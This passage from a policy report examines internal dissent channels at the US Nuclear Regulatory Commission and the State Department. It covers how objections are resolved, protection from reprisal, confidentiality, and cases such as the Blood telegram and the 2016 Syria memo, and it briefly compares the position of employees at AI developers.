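Van Schooten and Schwellenbach call a channel of this type a reporting mechanism. It succeeds if leaders learn of an opinion that layers of bureaucracy might have filtered out, whatever they then do about it. They contrast it with a resolution mechanism, in which the agency investigates the disagreement and reaches a conclusion. Resolution takes longer and needs more of the leadership's time, but in their view it is much more likely to produce an identifiable change. Most agencies with a resolution mechanism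 deal mainly with technical disagreements. NASA created one after the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, although it had had a narrower route for reporting safety concerns since the *Challenger* disaster of 1986.

### How the nuclear regulator decides a disagreement

The NRC set up its resolution mechanism, the Differing Professional Opinion, in 1980, a year after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, any employee or contractor can use it to dispute a technical, legal or policy decision. It also covers disagreements about administrative policies, which the Dissent Channel excludes. The decision must be final, and the person filing must first have tried to resolve the matter informally or must explain why they didn't.

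The programme manager then forms a panel of at least three people. Where possible, the panellists have relevant technical expertise and work outside the chains of command of everyone involved. One should come from a list the employee can supply. The panel first writes a summary of the issues, which all parties must approve. It then reads internal documents, interviews staff as needed, and writes a report.

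The panel's report goes to the employee and to a senior manager, usually the head of an office or region, who can consult other people before issuing a written decision. The procedure keeps the panel at a distance from the dispute, but the manager may be much closer to it. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal the decision to the executive director for operations, a senior career official. The executive director can handle the appeal in any way he or she likes, and the result is final.

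Investigating an objection is hard without questioning the person who made it, so resolution mechanisms usually do not allow anonymity. The NRC lets an employee remain anonymous by acting through a surrogate, who submits the objection and carries questions and answers between the panel and the employee.

One NRC employee objected to the agency's position on how companies could get permission to try new types of fuel in reactors, and appealed when the agency rejected the objection. In March 2019 the executive director told the employee that the agency had made or would make several important changes to its processes as a result. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach write that changed policies, clearer policies and commendations for the dissenter are not uncommon results of the NRC's procedures. They do not say how often employees won.

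The NRC's recommended limit for a case was 120 days, but most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. Even so, 89% of the employees who had filed an objection and answered a 2013 survey thought the panel had been timely. In a 2018 survey, most dissenters cared more about whether the procedures were effective than about how fast they were.

The NRC nevertheless set out to shorten the process. A 2018 review recommended letting the deciding manager use a smaller panel, or none if "a more extensive review is not required". This would save time in simple cases but also let the manager judge how much scrutiny an objection to the agency's own decision deserves. The agency said it would adopt all 20 of the review's recommendations.

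In 2006 the NRC added a second route, the Non-Concurrence Process, for employees who help write or review a document and disagree with it before it becomes final. Employees used it almost 15 times a year between 2010 and 2018, compared with a little over three times a year for the Differing Professional Opinion. The Non-Concurrence Process requires less work, and managers can probably change a draft more easily than a decision already announced.

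| Feature | Dissent Channel | Differing Professional Opinion | Non-Concurrence Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees who are US citizens | Employees and contractors | Employees who worked on the document |
| What they can dispute | Foreign policy | Final decisions on technical, legal or policy issues, including administration | A document that is not yet final |
| Who examines the objection | Policy Planning Staff | A panel of at least three, then a senior manager | Usually a senior manager |
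| What the author receives | A substantive reply | The panel's report and a written decision | At least one meeting, and a written evaluation on request |
| Time limit | Normally 30 to 60 working days | No firm limit; 120 days recommended | No firm limit |
| Appeal | None | Yes, for employees | Only on whether the objection qualifies |
| Published figures on use | No | Yes | Yes |

### Better procedure, uneasy staff

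Van Schooten and Schwellenbach compared channels at six federal agencies. Besides whether a channel resolves disagreements, they looked at whether contractors can use it, whether dissenters can appeal, how wide a range of subjects it covers, and how much the agency publishes about it. The NRC does better than the State Department on all of these four criteria. A dissenter at the NRC can ask the agency to publish the case file, with or without the dissenter's name, but management decides whether to release it and what to remove.

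But NRC staff do not seem to trust the procedure much. In a 2016 survey of people who had filed a Differing Professional Opinion, every respondent reported some negative consequence, such as changed duties or exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey of people who had used the Non-Concurrence Process, 75% said it had led to a worse performance rating. Both surveys measured what employees believed had happened to them, and the percentages rest on small numbers because few people use these procedures. An assessment of NRC employees in general, published in 2014, found that about 36% thought filing a Differing Professional Opinion did not harm a career, 18% thought it did, and 46% were unsure.

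These figures do not show that NRC staff are more afraid than diplomats. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach point out that no other agency had released comparable surveys. The NRC may therefore look worse partly because it asked the question and published the answer. Its managers do seem to share some of the State Department's attitudes. One former diplomat called using the Dissent Channel a "nuclear option". Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the NRC's regions and filed an objection himself, complained in 2017 that senior executives had called Differing Professional Opinions "nuclear bombs".

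A careful procedure may not be enough for a channel to work. A 2013 study commissioned by the NRC found that leaders' commitment was arguably the most important condition, ahead of clear policies, training, honest communication and regular evaluation. This also makes low use hard to interpret, since employees may avoid a channel because they are afraid or because they can already disagree openly with their bosses. Former senior officials gave Van Schooten and Schwellenbach the second explanation, while many career employees cited fear.

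### When a disagreement should be decided

A disagreement is worth deciding formally when experts could agree on what would settle it. If an engineer thinks a cooling pump will fail in a flood, other engineers can test the pump, check the calculations and say whether the engineer is right. Sending a polite reply and filing the objection away would be irresponsible, because the question can be answered and somebody could get hurt.

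Nobody can test the arms sale in this way, because the government cannot make the sale and also see what would have happened without it. If a war breaks out, people will still disagree about the cause. The decision also depends on how much the United States should risk for a friendly government, which expertise cannot settle. If a panel of three officials could overrule the Secretary on it, they would be substituting their own judgement for that of someone who answers to an elected president. For a choice of this kind, the right to a hearing and a reasoned reply is about as much as an employee can expect.

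Technical and policy questions are harder to separate in practice, though. Nuclear regulators also have to choose how much risk the public should bear. The dispute over trial fuel was largely about which approval procedure applied, so no experiment could have answered it. The NRC could still resolve it because it had rules to interpret. An agreed standard, such as a law or a published commitment, can therefore make it possible to decide a question that no test could settle.

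Most policy disagreements also contain some claims that an independent person could check. The officer at the embassy may argue that the new weapons would let the buyer strike its neighbour's capital, that the embassy's reports understate the buyer's hostility, and that the friendship is not worth the danger. Military analysts can work out the weapons' range, and someone from outside the embassy can compare its reports with the underlying intelligence. Only the last claim has to go to the Secretary, who would judge it better knowing the answers to the first two.

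This would not require the Secretary to give up any authority. The State Department could split the work as the NRC does, where a panel investigates and a manager decides. Cost is a weak objection at the current volume, since Berndt and Holzer count an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, and many would need no investigation.

Time is a bigger problem, since an inquiry that takes 200 days is no help with a sale planned for next month. A department could run a quick inquiry into one or two facts, or delay the decision until the inquiry is finished. Delay is easiest to justify when the decision would be hard to undo and waiting a few weeks would do little harm. But if every dissent automatically stopped the policy, any employee could hold up any decision by writing a memo, so a senior official would have to decide when to wait.

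A formal decision has another drawback when the dispute is about a forecast. If a panel rules in March that the arms sale will not lead to war, the department may treat the matter as closed, and the officer will find it harder to raise it again in September, when the buyer's troops are moving towards the border. It is better to agree on a date to review the forecast.

The State Department could adopt one part of the NRC's procedure with almost no extra work, even for questions that nobody can decide. Before drafting a reply, the Policy Planning Staff could send the dissenter a short summary of the issues and ask whether it is accurate. In 1974, an officer in Honduras reported apparent crimes and got an answer about travel guidance. With this step, the officer could have pointed out the misunderstanding before the reply was drafted.

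## Protection from reprisal

Every dissent message carries its author's name. An officer who opposes an arms sale that the ambassador supports therefore has to sign the objection, and the ambassador can influence the officer's next evaluation.

The State Department's rule forbids "any penalty, reprisal, or recrimination" against people who use the Dissent Channel and bars managers from discouraging its use. Ambassadors must protect dissenters at their own embassies, though they are also the people a dissent is most likely to annoy.

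The rule is most specific about evaluation reports. A supervisor may not mention an employee's use of the channel negatively or mark the employee down, even indirectly, for opinions in a dissent message. An employee who finds such a comment can file a grievance.

An employee who suspects reprisal reports it to the Inspector General, with a copy to the director of the Policy Planning Staff. The two offices consult, and the Inspector General investigates "if warranted" and determines whether reprisal occurred. The Inspector General can only recommend a punishment to senior officials. The punishment can be a letter of reprimand, suspension or dismissal, and can also include civil penalties and, rarely, criminal ones.

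The department's leaders therefore decide what happens to a manager who breaks the rule. They also control the rule, which rests on the Secretary's general authority to run the department, so a Secretary could presumably rewrite it without Congress's approval.

### What the rule has trouble reaching

A ban on "any penalty" covers a worse posting in principle. But Foreign Service officers change jobs regularly and compete for the good ones, and an office choosing among several qualified people can easily find a respectable reason to prefer someone else. A promotion panel that knows nothing about a dissent may still pass over the dissenter because a supervisor's praise was lukewarm. Reputation is even harder to protect, since no rule can make colleagues want to work with someone. Bird found that most officers in the early 1980s wanted to be known as team players and believed that the label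 "dissenter" would hurt their careers.

Thomas Boyatt lost his job as head of the Cyprus office within days of sending his 1974 dissent. The timing suggests reprisal, though a Secretary is also entitled to choose who runs an office. Boyatt later became an ambassador, after Henry Kissinger had left the department, so the change of Secretary seems to have helped him more than the rule against reprisal did.

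Arthur Purcell, a labour officer in Melbourne, did prove reprisal. In January 1977 he submitted his annual report on Australian labour relations. The ambassador, James Hargrove, held it for more than a month, then forwarded it with a note calling it "tendentious". The embassy also wrote a rival report. When Purcell found out that the embassy was refusing to forward his reporting, he began sending it through the Dissent Channel. He filed as many as a dozen messages that year. In the spring he received the lowest rating of his career. Hargrove's successor, Philip Alston, asked Washington to transfer Purcell and, according to Purcell, told him he had little chance of winning a fight with an ambassador. Purcell took early retirement at the end of 1977 but kept pursuing his complaint.

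In November 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that Purcell had been "penalized for using the Dissent Channel" and ruled that the bad ratings should come out of his file. The board had specific claims to examine because the rating officer had given three examples of Purcell's poor judgement. An expert witness thought all three showed good judgement that the rating officer had not understood. If the rating officer had only called Purcell difficult, Purcell would have had much more trouble disproving it, since the board itself remarked on his "somewhat 'angular' personality".

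Purcell also wanted reprimands placed in the files of the officials responsible. Almost a year after Purcell had left the Service, the board refused because neither ambassador was a career officer and so neither had a file.

In January 1994 Jean Kennedy Smith, the US ambassador to Ireland, recommended a visa for Gerry Adams, the president of Sinn Féin, and four of her officers objected through the Dissent Channel. After a year-long investigation, the State Department's Inspector General found "inescapable evidence" that she had retaliated against two of them, according to The Irish Times' *State Department apology for Dodd for accusations in Kennedy Smith report*. The embassy had excluded the two from social functions and given them critical performance reviews, according to The Independent's *US ambassador slated over Adams visa row*.

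Secretary of State Warren Christopher reprimanded Kennedy Smith. Officials described the reprimand as mild and said there was no question of her leaving her post, according to The Irish Times' *US envoy censured for her handling of complaints by officials*. She denied retaliating and pointed out that she had strongly recommended two of the four dissenters for promotion, according to The Irish Times' *US envoy denies retaliation against staff*. Her defence shows how hard it is to prove motive. An ambassador might treat two dissenters well and two badly because she judged all four on their work, or because she resented only two of them.

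The Foreign Service Journal (1996) described the cable's results for the two officers as "retribution and frustration". Although they had won their case, the ambassador they had complained about still ran the embassy.

### The Blood telegram

The only protection for the staff who sent the Blood telegram was a promise the department had made six weeks earlier. In March 1971 Pakistan's army began killing Bengalis in East Pakistan to suppress a separatist movement. Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, sent a series of cables urging Washington to condemn the killings publicly. Kopp writes in *The State of Dissent in the Foreign Service* that neither Blood nor Secretary Rogers knew that Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, was using Pakistan as a go-between in secret approaches to China.

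On 6 April Bell, Bourquein and other members of Blood's staff sent a joint protest, *Telegram From the Consulate General in Dacca to the Department of State*, which began by mentioning the recent proposals for "openness" in the Foreign Service. They accused their government of failing to denounce atrocities and the suppression of democracy, and of failing to take forceful measures to protect American citizens, while "bending over backwards" to placate Pakistan's leaders. They called this "what many will consider moral bankruptcy".

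Washington held that the conflict was an internal matter for Pakistan. The signers replied that "the overworked term genocide" applied to it. They noted that the government's own latest policy paper defined American interests in Pakistan as mainly humanitarian, not strategic. They promised specific proposals in a separate telegram.

Blood did not sign, but he wrote in a note at the end that he shared his officers' views and thought it wrong to sign while he was in charge of the post. He also argued that the Bengalis would probably win and create an independent Bangladesh, so it would be foolish to lose their goodwill by backing the likely loser. India entered the war in December, Pakistan soon surrendered, and Bangladesh became independent.

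Sources disagree about how many people dissented. The telegram lists 20 names, and the Congressional Research Service also gives 20 besides Blood. ADST's *Our government has evidenced moral bankruptcy* (2014), from an association that collects diplomats' oral histories, gives Blood and 29 colleagues. That total may include nine South Asia specialists in Washington who wrote to Rogers the same day to support the telegram. Berndt and Holzer mention only seven consulate staff. They may be leaving out signers from other agencies, but the printed list does not show the signers' agencies. The safest figure for the telegram itself is 20 signers, plus Blood's endorsement.

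The State Department replied the next day, with Rogers's approval, that reports of atrocities conflicted and that it had not been silent. It also reviewed its spokesman's recent statements. None of them had addressed the atrocities reported from Dhaka, according to the editorial notes to Bell and colleagues' telegram. The ambassador to Pakistan, Joseph Farland, supported his staff's right to speak and suggested reviewing the policy.

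Kissinger believed that the staff had written the telegram to leak it. In his memoirs, he suggested that the consulate had given it a low classification so that more people in Washington would read it. According to Kissinger, Rogers thought it "outrageous" that diplomats were writing petitions instead of reports.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the Nixon administration then pressed Rogers to reassign Blood to Washington. Blood lost his post, and Kopp writes that Blood's career was stunted from then on. The same year, AFSA gave Blood its Christian Herter Award for constructive dissent. Rogers presided at the ceremony, and Blood later said he thought the Secretary was "a little embarrassed". In 2015 the American ambassador to Bangladesh gave its government an official copy of the telegram.

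Today's rule would probably not have kept Blood in his post. The pressure came from the White House, where the State Department's Inspector General has no authority. A transfer is also harder to challenge than a bad evaluation, because the department routinely moves people and a transfer contains no criticism that a board can check. The rule might not even have covered Blood, since it protects people who use the channel and he had only endorsed and transmitted his staff's message.

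### The travel-ban dissent

In January 2017 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that halted the refugee programme and barred citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries from entering the United States. State Department employees drafted a dissent message against it and circulated it electronically for signatures. Nearly 1,000 people signed, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, while Kopp gives a reported figure of more than 1,000. Either figure would be about one in 25 of the department's Foreign Service and Civil Service employees. The 2016 Syria memo had 51 signatures, which was unusually many at the time.

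The message leaked before its authors delivered it. On 30 January the White House spokesman, Sean Spicer, said that the "career bureaucrats" who objected to the order "should either get with the program, or they can go". *The Nation* called this a thinly veiled threat.

Spicer mentioned only obeying and leaving. He could say that he was repeating the usual terms of the job, and the State Department tells applicants much the same on its careers page. But the department also tells them there that they can dissent internally, so an employee can object and stay. If an ambassador had said what Spicer did to a dissenter, it would have been hard to distinguish from the discouragement that the rule forbids. The department could not discipline Spicer for it because he worked for the President.

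Neither the Congressional Research Service nor Kopp reports that the department punished any of the signers. The number of signers may have helped protect them, because a department cannot easily dismiss a thousand people at once. But both accounts were written later in 2017, within months of the message, and a missed promotion can take years to show up and may never become public.

### How much diplomats fear the channel

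The evidence on fear of reprisal at the State Department comes from interviews, individual cases and the number of dissent messages sent. Bird counted 28 messages in 1977, under President Carter, but only five in 1983 and three in 1984, under President Reagan. Many officers told him they were afraid to use the channel. John Reinertson, who had just finished a term as chair of the Open Forum, called fear "fairly pervasive".

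The fall in messages is weaker evidence than it looks. Purcell may have sent a dozen of the 1977 messages. If so, the number from everyone else fell from about 16 to five. Alfred Atherton, the head of the Foreign Service's personnel system, thought the decline might even be a sign of success, because officers could express different views in other ways. Michael Armacost, the department's third-ranking official, said he did not know whether the cause was orthodoxy or "fear of the consequences".

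Van Schooten and Schwellenbach heard from career employees who cited fear, and from some dissent channel users who reported no retaliation. POGO's *New Report Finds Policy Dissent Channels for Federal Workers Fall Short* recommends that agencies disclose whether users have reported retaliation, which would help employees judge the risk. It also recommends anonymous dissent. That would make reprisal harder, although in a small embassy the argument itself may reveal who wrote it.

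Some diplomats have had much better experiences. Rohit Nepal, AFSA's vice president for the State Department, writes that he disagreed with parts of American policy under presidents of both parties and continued to receive strong evaluations, in *Fidelity, Dissent and Hypocrisy*, which is otherwise sharply critical of the department. Government Executive reported that employees praised the department's leaders for encouraging dissent during the war in Gaza (*State Dept. employees praise Biden administration for encouraging dissent*, 2023). A spokesman said at the time that Secretary Antony Blinken welcomed the Dissent Channel and wanted to hear employees' opinions.

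Some dissenters have also risen to senior posts. Besides Boyatt, Kopp names Howard Schaffer, who became ambassador to Bangladesh in 1984. Kopp says Schaffer signed the Blood telegram, but his name is not on it. He may have been one of the specialists who supported it from Washington. Such successes are easier to find than failures, because ambassadors are public figures and officers who retire early usually are not.

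The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA) gives four awards for constructive dissent each year, and many have gone to people for arguments they made outside the Dissent Channel. The awards can improve a dissenter's standing among colleagues, but AFSA does not control promotions. Tex Harris, who reported on human rights in Argentina, had antagonised his ambassador before he used the channel in the late 1970s, and he received extremely poor ratings. In 1984 AFSA honoured his "bureaucratic courage", but the department had not promoted him since his posting in Argentina. He later became president of AFSA.

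### Protection in 2025 and 2026

The State Department's *Review of official and personal capacity public communications* (2026), a rule dated 2 September, still mentions the Dissent Channel, as does its *Post Organization* (2026), in a paragraph that dates from 2006. These documents show that the department has kept the channel, but not that it answers messages or protects the people who send them.

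*State Department Changes Core Precepts* (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025) reports that the department added "fidelity" to its criteria for promotion and tenure in July 2025. The criteria, which apply to all ranks until 2028, include "zealously executing" policy, "protecting and promoting executive power", and aligning oneself and one's team "quickly and completely" with current goals. Employees told Defense One (2025) that they feared the change would end constructive dissent and make promotion panels judge officers on their willingness to yield to political pressure.

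A senior official defended the change to Fox News, saying it was "unbelievable" that fidelity had not been a criterion already. The fidelity criterion replaced one on diversity, equity and inclusion, which had also asked officers to show they supported an administration's priorities.

An officer can show fidelity and still use the Dissent Channel. In 1970 AFSA promised the President complete support once he had decided, and an officer can argue against an arms sale in a confidential memo and then carry it out energetically. But under the new criteria, officers are also told to resolve "uncertainty on the side of fidelity to one's chain of command", according to Nepal, who takes this as an instruction to suppress their own judgement. A supervisor who resents a dissent could give its author a low mark for fidelity without mentioning the message. The rule on evaluation reports forbids that,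 but the officer would have to prove that the dissent led to the low mark.

A new evaluation form may make such proof harder. In *State Department's New Evaluation System Further Erodes Merit-based Promotions* (2026), AFSA complains that the form's criteria are vague and that the department introduced it more than three-quarters of the way through the year under review. Purcell won his case because his supervisor had given examples that an expert could check.

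A good record also protects officers less than it used to. AFSA's *Statement on the 2025 Foreign Service Promotion Lists* (2025) estimates that layoffs had affected at least ten of the people the department promoted that year. AFSA gathered the figure from its members because the department would not release the information. In December 2025 the department also promoted some officers retroactively, saying that the old diversity criterion had distorted the 2024 results. AFSA's *Serious Concerns Over the Department of State's Retroactive Promotion Actions* (2025) calls the process opaque.

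None of this shows that the department has dismissed people for using the Dissent Channel. Most of the criticism comes from AFSA, which represents the officers and also objects that the department did not negotiate over the evaluation form. But layoffs can frighten dissenters even if the choices were not political, because employees can see that a strong record may not protect their jobs. A contributor to The Foreign Service Journal (2025) argued that the administration was deliberately using fear to make some employees leave and keep the rest from disagreeing.

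Some civil servants have also lost formal protection. In its September 2026 rule, the department lists "Schedule Policy/Career" staff among its employees. The Trump administration created this category for career officials in jobs that influence policy, and agencies can dismiss them without the usual procedures and appeals. The rule does not specify how many there are, but they probably include people whose work gives them good reason to use the channel.

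### When a written promise is worth having

The reprisal rule bars the State Department from transferring, passing over or dismissing an officer for dissenting, but it allows those actions for other reasons. A rule like this works best where the employer has to give reasons for its decisions.

Where job security is strong, a department that wants to remove the officer who opposed the arms sale has to document poor work, and the officer can read the documents and challenge them before a board. The written rule adds to this protection by preventing the department from using the dissent itself as evidence of poor work. Without the rule, a supervisor could openly write that the officer had resisted the embassy's policy, and a board might accept that as fair criticism.

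Where job security is weak, the department may not have to document anything, so the officer would have to prove a manager's motive, perhaps without any useful records. The rule would still restrain managers who want to obey it and give an Inspector General a reason to ask questions. But a dissenter would depend mainly on the goodwill of the leaders whose policy the message attacked. The promise of protection could even do harm by persuading a cautious employee to sign a message and take a risk that the rule cannot remove.

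Two people who sign the same dissent can therefore have very different protection. A Foreign Service officer can still take a bad evaluation to the Grievance Board, while a civil servant in Schedule Policy/Career may lose the job without a comparable appeal. Employees of private American companies, including AI developers, are usually closer to the civil servant's position. A rule to protect them would have to require more of the employer. For example, it could require the employer to give a written reason for any dismissal, demotion or unwanted transfer in the two years after a dissent, and to have that reason reviewed by someone who does not answer to the managers involved.

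## Confidentiality and the Syria memo of 2016

The Dissent Channel is confidential but not anonymous. The department's leaders know who wrote a dissent, and the department keeps the message and the author's name from the public. The rule governing the channel, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes the messages and their authors' identities as "a most sensitive element in the internal deliberative process". Ambassadors have to safeguard both.

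Confidentiality helps an officer who worries about newspapers or foreign governments, but not one who worries about the department's own leaders. Anonymity would hide the officer's name from the department as well. In March 2018 the website Talking Points Memo reported that two officials responsible for sidelining a civil servant suspected of disloyalty to President Trump were also in charge of the Dissent Channel. The National Security Archive's *Presidential Records Act Case Draws Attention to White House’s Disappearing Messaging Apps* (2018) pointed out that the job probably gave them access to dissenters' names.

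But anonymity makes a judgement about policy harder to assess. Anyone can check a receipt for a bribe without knowing who sent it, while a forecast about a war deserves more weight if the reader knows that its author spent five years working on the country. Some AI companies run anonymous hotlines, and someone reading a message from one could not be sure of the sender's experience.

### The argument for secrecy

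The department's main reason for secrecy is that people speak more frankly in private. Nicholas Burns, once the department's third-ranking official, stressed that confidentiality makes internal discussion of policy possible. Berndt and Holzer add that a leak can turn a dissent into a political weapon against the dissenter or senior officials. The case for secrecy is stronger in diplomacy than in most offices. An officer may need to write that a friendly president is losing control of his army, and a Secretary who agrees that a policy is failing cannot say so where the other side in a negotiation will read it. But secrecy also spares officials embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies to a given message.

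For decades the department also refused to release dissents under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. It cited Exemption 5, in particular the deliberative process privilege, which covers advice that officials give one another before a decision. In 1997 the National Security Archive asked for every dissent message since 1971 and every reply. The department refused in 2003. According to the National Security Archive's *Complaint* (2017), an appeals panel ruled in 2005 that such messages were "deliberative and pre-decisional" and withheld about 530 documents completely, releasing seven in full and 60 in part.

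"Pre-decisional" is an odd word for many of these messages, because a diplomat who criticizes a policy the President announced last year is writing after the decision. The department could answer that governments revise their policies all the time, so the message is advice about the next decision. But by that reasoning, almost any criticism of a policy would always be pre-decisional.

The FOIA Improvement Act, which President Obama signed on 30 June 2016, ended the deliberative process privilege for records that are at least 25 years old when someone requests them. The National Security Archive filed a new request the same day for Dissent Channel messages up to July 1991. It had received nothing by April 2017, when it sued. On 15 March 2018 it posted dozens of messages and replies.

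The public can now see how the department answered critics of the Vietnam War but knows far less about how it answers critics today. When Best requested the messages of 2016 and early 2017, the department estimated that it would need a year, and the published correspondence shows no release. The department can invoke the privilege until 2041 for a message written in 2016. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the department meets its duty to reply. In January 2021 employees sent a dissent asking the department to denounce the riot at the Capitol. As of that November, the department had not disclosed whether it had replied, according to the National Security Archive's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021).

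The State Department once refused to give a retired diplomat a copy of his own dissent. In March 1994 E. Wayne Merry, who was in charge of reporting on Russian domestic politics at the embassy in Moscow, sent a long essay criticizing American pressure on Russia to adopt radical market reforms. In *Whose Russia Is It Anyway?*, Merry (1994) gave his name and job and said that he had no objection to its distribution. After retiring in 1998 he requested a copy. The department refused, and on appeal it explained that releasing a dissent to its author might discourage other people from using the channel.

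That is less absurd than it sounds, because anyone can normally read a document released under the act, but Merry was content with that. Confidentiality protects both the author's identity and the department's internal discussion, and an author can waive only the protection of his or her identity. The Policy Planning Staff sent its comments to Moscow in September 1994, about six months after the dissent and after Merry had left. He first saw them in 2024, when the Archive obtained the dissent and the comments after a lawsuit.

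Merry, in *1994 Moscow Embassy Dissent Channel Message*, also regrets having used the channel. His ambassador, Thomas Pickering, had offered to send the essay as an ordinary cable, labelled as one person's opinion, which other agencies in Washington would have received. The Treasury's representative at the embassy objected that it would give Larry Summers, a senior Treasury official, "a heart attack". Merry chose the Dissent Channel to end the quarrel. He believes that, as a result, his views barely reached whatever debate was going on. The Deputy Secretary read the essay carefully and sent the embassy a thoughtful response, but lower-level officials and other agencies did much of the work on Russia policy, and a confidential dissent might never reach them.

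### What the Syria memo asked for

In June 2016 a dissent memo on Syria reached far more readers than the rule allows. The country's civil war had by then lasted five years and killed more than 400,000 people. President Bashar al-Assad was fighting rebel groups with help from Russia and Iran, and the Islamic State (ISIS) held part of the country. Obama had authorised air strikes on the Islamic State and other designated terrorist groups but not on Assad's forces, according to PBS. The United States gave some rebels military aid but relied mainly on diplomacy to remove Assad. In February it had arranged a partial ceasefire with Russia, called the "cessation of hostilities", which Assad's forces kept breaking.

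The dissenters wanted the United States to enforce that ceasefire. In a draft published as the State Department's *State Dept Dissent Memo* (2016), they called for targeted strikes in response to "egregious regime violations". The strikes would use aircraft and "stand-off" weapons, such as missiles fired from a safe distance. The dissenters assumed that no American ground forces would be involved.

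Their goal was a negotiated settlement. They argued that Assad would not compromise while he had the advantage and faced no consequences for breaking the ceasefire. Strikes would punish violations and show him and his backers that he could not win by force. Once the ceasefire held, the United States could press for a transitional government with full executive powers. They wanted a single, disciplined negotiation with the full backing of the White House, modelled on the talks on Iran's nuclear programme.

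The signers gave both moral and strategic reasons for this. They argued that defeating the Islamic State would take the help of Sunni Arabs, who saw Assad as the greater enemy because he was bombing and starving them, and that limiting his bombing would reduce the flow of refugees into neighbouring countries and Europe. They also pointed to a 17 May declaration by the countries sponsoring the peace talks, under which a party that persistently broke the ceasefire could lose its protection. The declaration allowed ministers to act but did not oblige them to, so the dispute was over policy and not over a broken commitment.

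CNN (2016) reported that the memo urged regime change as the only way to defeat the Islamic State. Robert Ford, a former ambassador to Syria who had resigned in 2014 over American policy there, disagreed. He wrote for the Middle East Institute that the memo supported the administration's goal of a negotiated new government and left Assad's future to the Syrians. The memo's passages on diplomacy support Ford's reading, although a transitional body with full executive powers would have left Assad little power even if he had remained president.

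Fifty-one people signed the memo. Landler (2016), in *51 U.S. Diplomats Urge Strikes against Assad in Syria*, described almost all of them as mid-level officials who had worked on Syria in the previous five years. They ranged from a desk officer in Washington to a former deputy to the ambassador in Damascus.

### The leak and the meeting with Kerry

Senior officials had only just received the memo when the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported on it on 16 June. The Nation's *The Diplomats' Revolt on Syria* reports that a State Department official had given the *Times* a draft, which the newspaper posted online. The draft was labelled "sensitive but unclassified". The department then classified the memo, so its spokesman could not discuss it even though the draft was public.

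Secretary of State John Kerry was in an awkward position because he agreed with much of the memo. He had argued inside the administration for military pressure on Assad, but Obama had resisted. On 17 June, in Copenhagen, Kerry called the memo an important statement and said he respected the process, according to WBUR's *The Call For A Real U.S. Military Threat In Syria* (2016). Three days later, The Washington Times (2016) quoted him calling it "very good" and saying he would meet the signers.

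Kerry met some of the dissenters for half an hour on 21 June. David Sanger of the *New York Times*, who spoke to several participants, counted eight, while Reuters' *Kerry meets authors of dissenting cable on U.S. Syria policy* (2016) put the number at about ten. Kerry was careful not to agree with them. He asked what the legal basis for bombing Assad's forces would be without a resolution from the United Nations or even NATO. He also asked what would happen if American aircraft encountered the Russian air force or Assad's side shot down an American pilot, and how strikes would affect the war against the Islamic State.

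According to Sanger, even some of the people who ran Syria diplomacy from day to day had never heard the administration's reasons for caution. This was a serious failure of ordinary communication, because officials who don't know the reasons for a policy can hardly defend it well abroad or criticise it well at home. Half an hour with the Secretary helped repair this.

The White House was less receptive. On the morning of the meeting, Vice President Joe Biden told CBS that the administration had considered all these ideas long before, and that none of the recommendations included an answer on how to carry it out. Another senior official, quoted in The Himalayan Times' *Obama, despite dissent on Syria, not shifting toward strikes on Assad*, said high-level consideration of such proposals would depend on whether they fitted the administration's view that the conflict had no military solution.

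If "no military solution" meant that the United States should not use force against Assad, no dissent proposing force could have passed the test. If it meant that neither side could win the war by fighting, the signers agreed, and they wanted strikes to convince Assad of it. In a useful reply, the administration would have told the signers which meaning it intended.

Obama never ordered the strikes. On the day of the meeting, Kerry was again talking to the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, about how to enforce the ceasefire. In April 2017 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the memo had changed policy. President Trump fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase that month, but this was a single strike in response to a chemical attack, so we can learn little from it about whether a sustained threat would have made the 2016 ceasefire hold.

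### Would strikes have worked?

The signers' best claim to attention was their experience. The Christian Science Monitor's *How 51 American diplomats are determined to stop Assad* traced the memo to five years of evidence that Assad would ignore diplomacy not backed by force. On the day the story broke, the CIA director told Congress that Assad was in a stronger position than a year earlier, according to *Dozens of U.S. diplomats urge military* (Beech and Jensen, 2016). This supported the signers' diagnosis, since a leader whose position is improving has little reason to negotiate. Ford also had a precedent in the American diplomat Richard Holbrooke, who had used NATO air power in the 1990s to change Serbian calculations over Bosnia.

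Assad was stronger, however, because Russian aircraft were bombing his opponents, and the comparison with Bosnia is weakest here. Some of Kerry's diplomats thought that earlier in the war the United States could have grounded Assad's planes by cratering the runways. By 2016 the same attack risked killing Russians. The signers admitted that relations with Russia could get worse and that Assad might survive the strikes. They denied wanting "a slippery slope" to war with Russia, but they offered no plan for stopping escalation once it began.

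Ashley Deeks, a law professor, and a co-author set out the objections in Just Security's *Would airstrikes against Assad be lawful and effective?* They found nothing in the memo to support the assumption that limited strikes would make the ceasefire more likely to hold, and nothing about the law. The President might have needed Congress's approval under the US Constitution, and without it the War Powers Resolution would probably have limited the operation to 60 days, which Assad could have waited out. The UN Charter also forbids using force against another state without the Security Council's authorisation, except in self-defence. If the strikes failed, Assad could boast of having defied the United States.

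The signers also did not say what would happen if the strikes led to Assad's fall. Obama's military commanders had asked this question, and Landler noted that the draft did not address it. Simon and Stevenson, in *Why the U.S. Military Can’t Fix Syria*, pointed to Iraq in 2003 and Libya in 2011, where American intervention had left the region less stable. Anyone who proposes "shifting the tide of the conflict" against a government, as the signers did, should consider that it might collapse, even if the aim is to enforce a ceasefire and not to overthrow anyone.

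The memo was therefore more convincing about what was wrong than about what to do, perhaps partly because a dissent message needs no clearance. The department's lawyers would have reviewed an ordinary proposal to bomb another country's armed forces, and would have raised the questions about Congress and the Charter at once. Dissenters can still ask a lawyer for comments. The department could also have invited the signers to answer Kerry's questions in a second memo. The Dissent Channel process ends with the reply, but on a question this complicated, the first exchange often shows only where the disagreement lies.

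### What the leak changed

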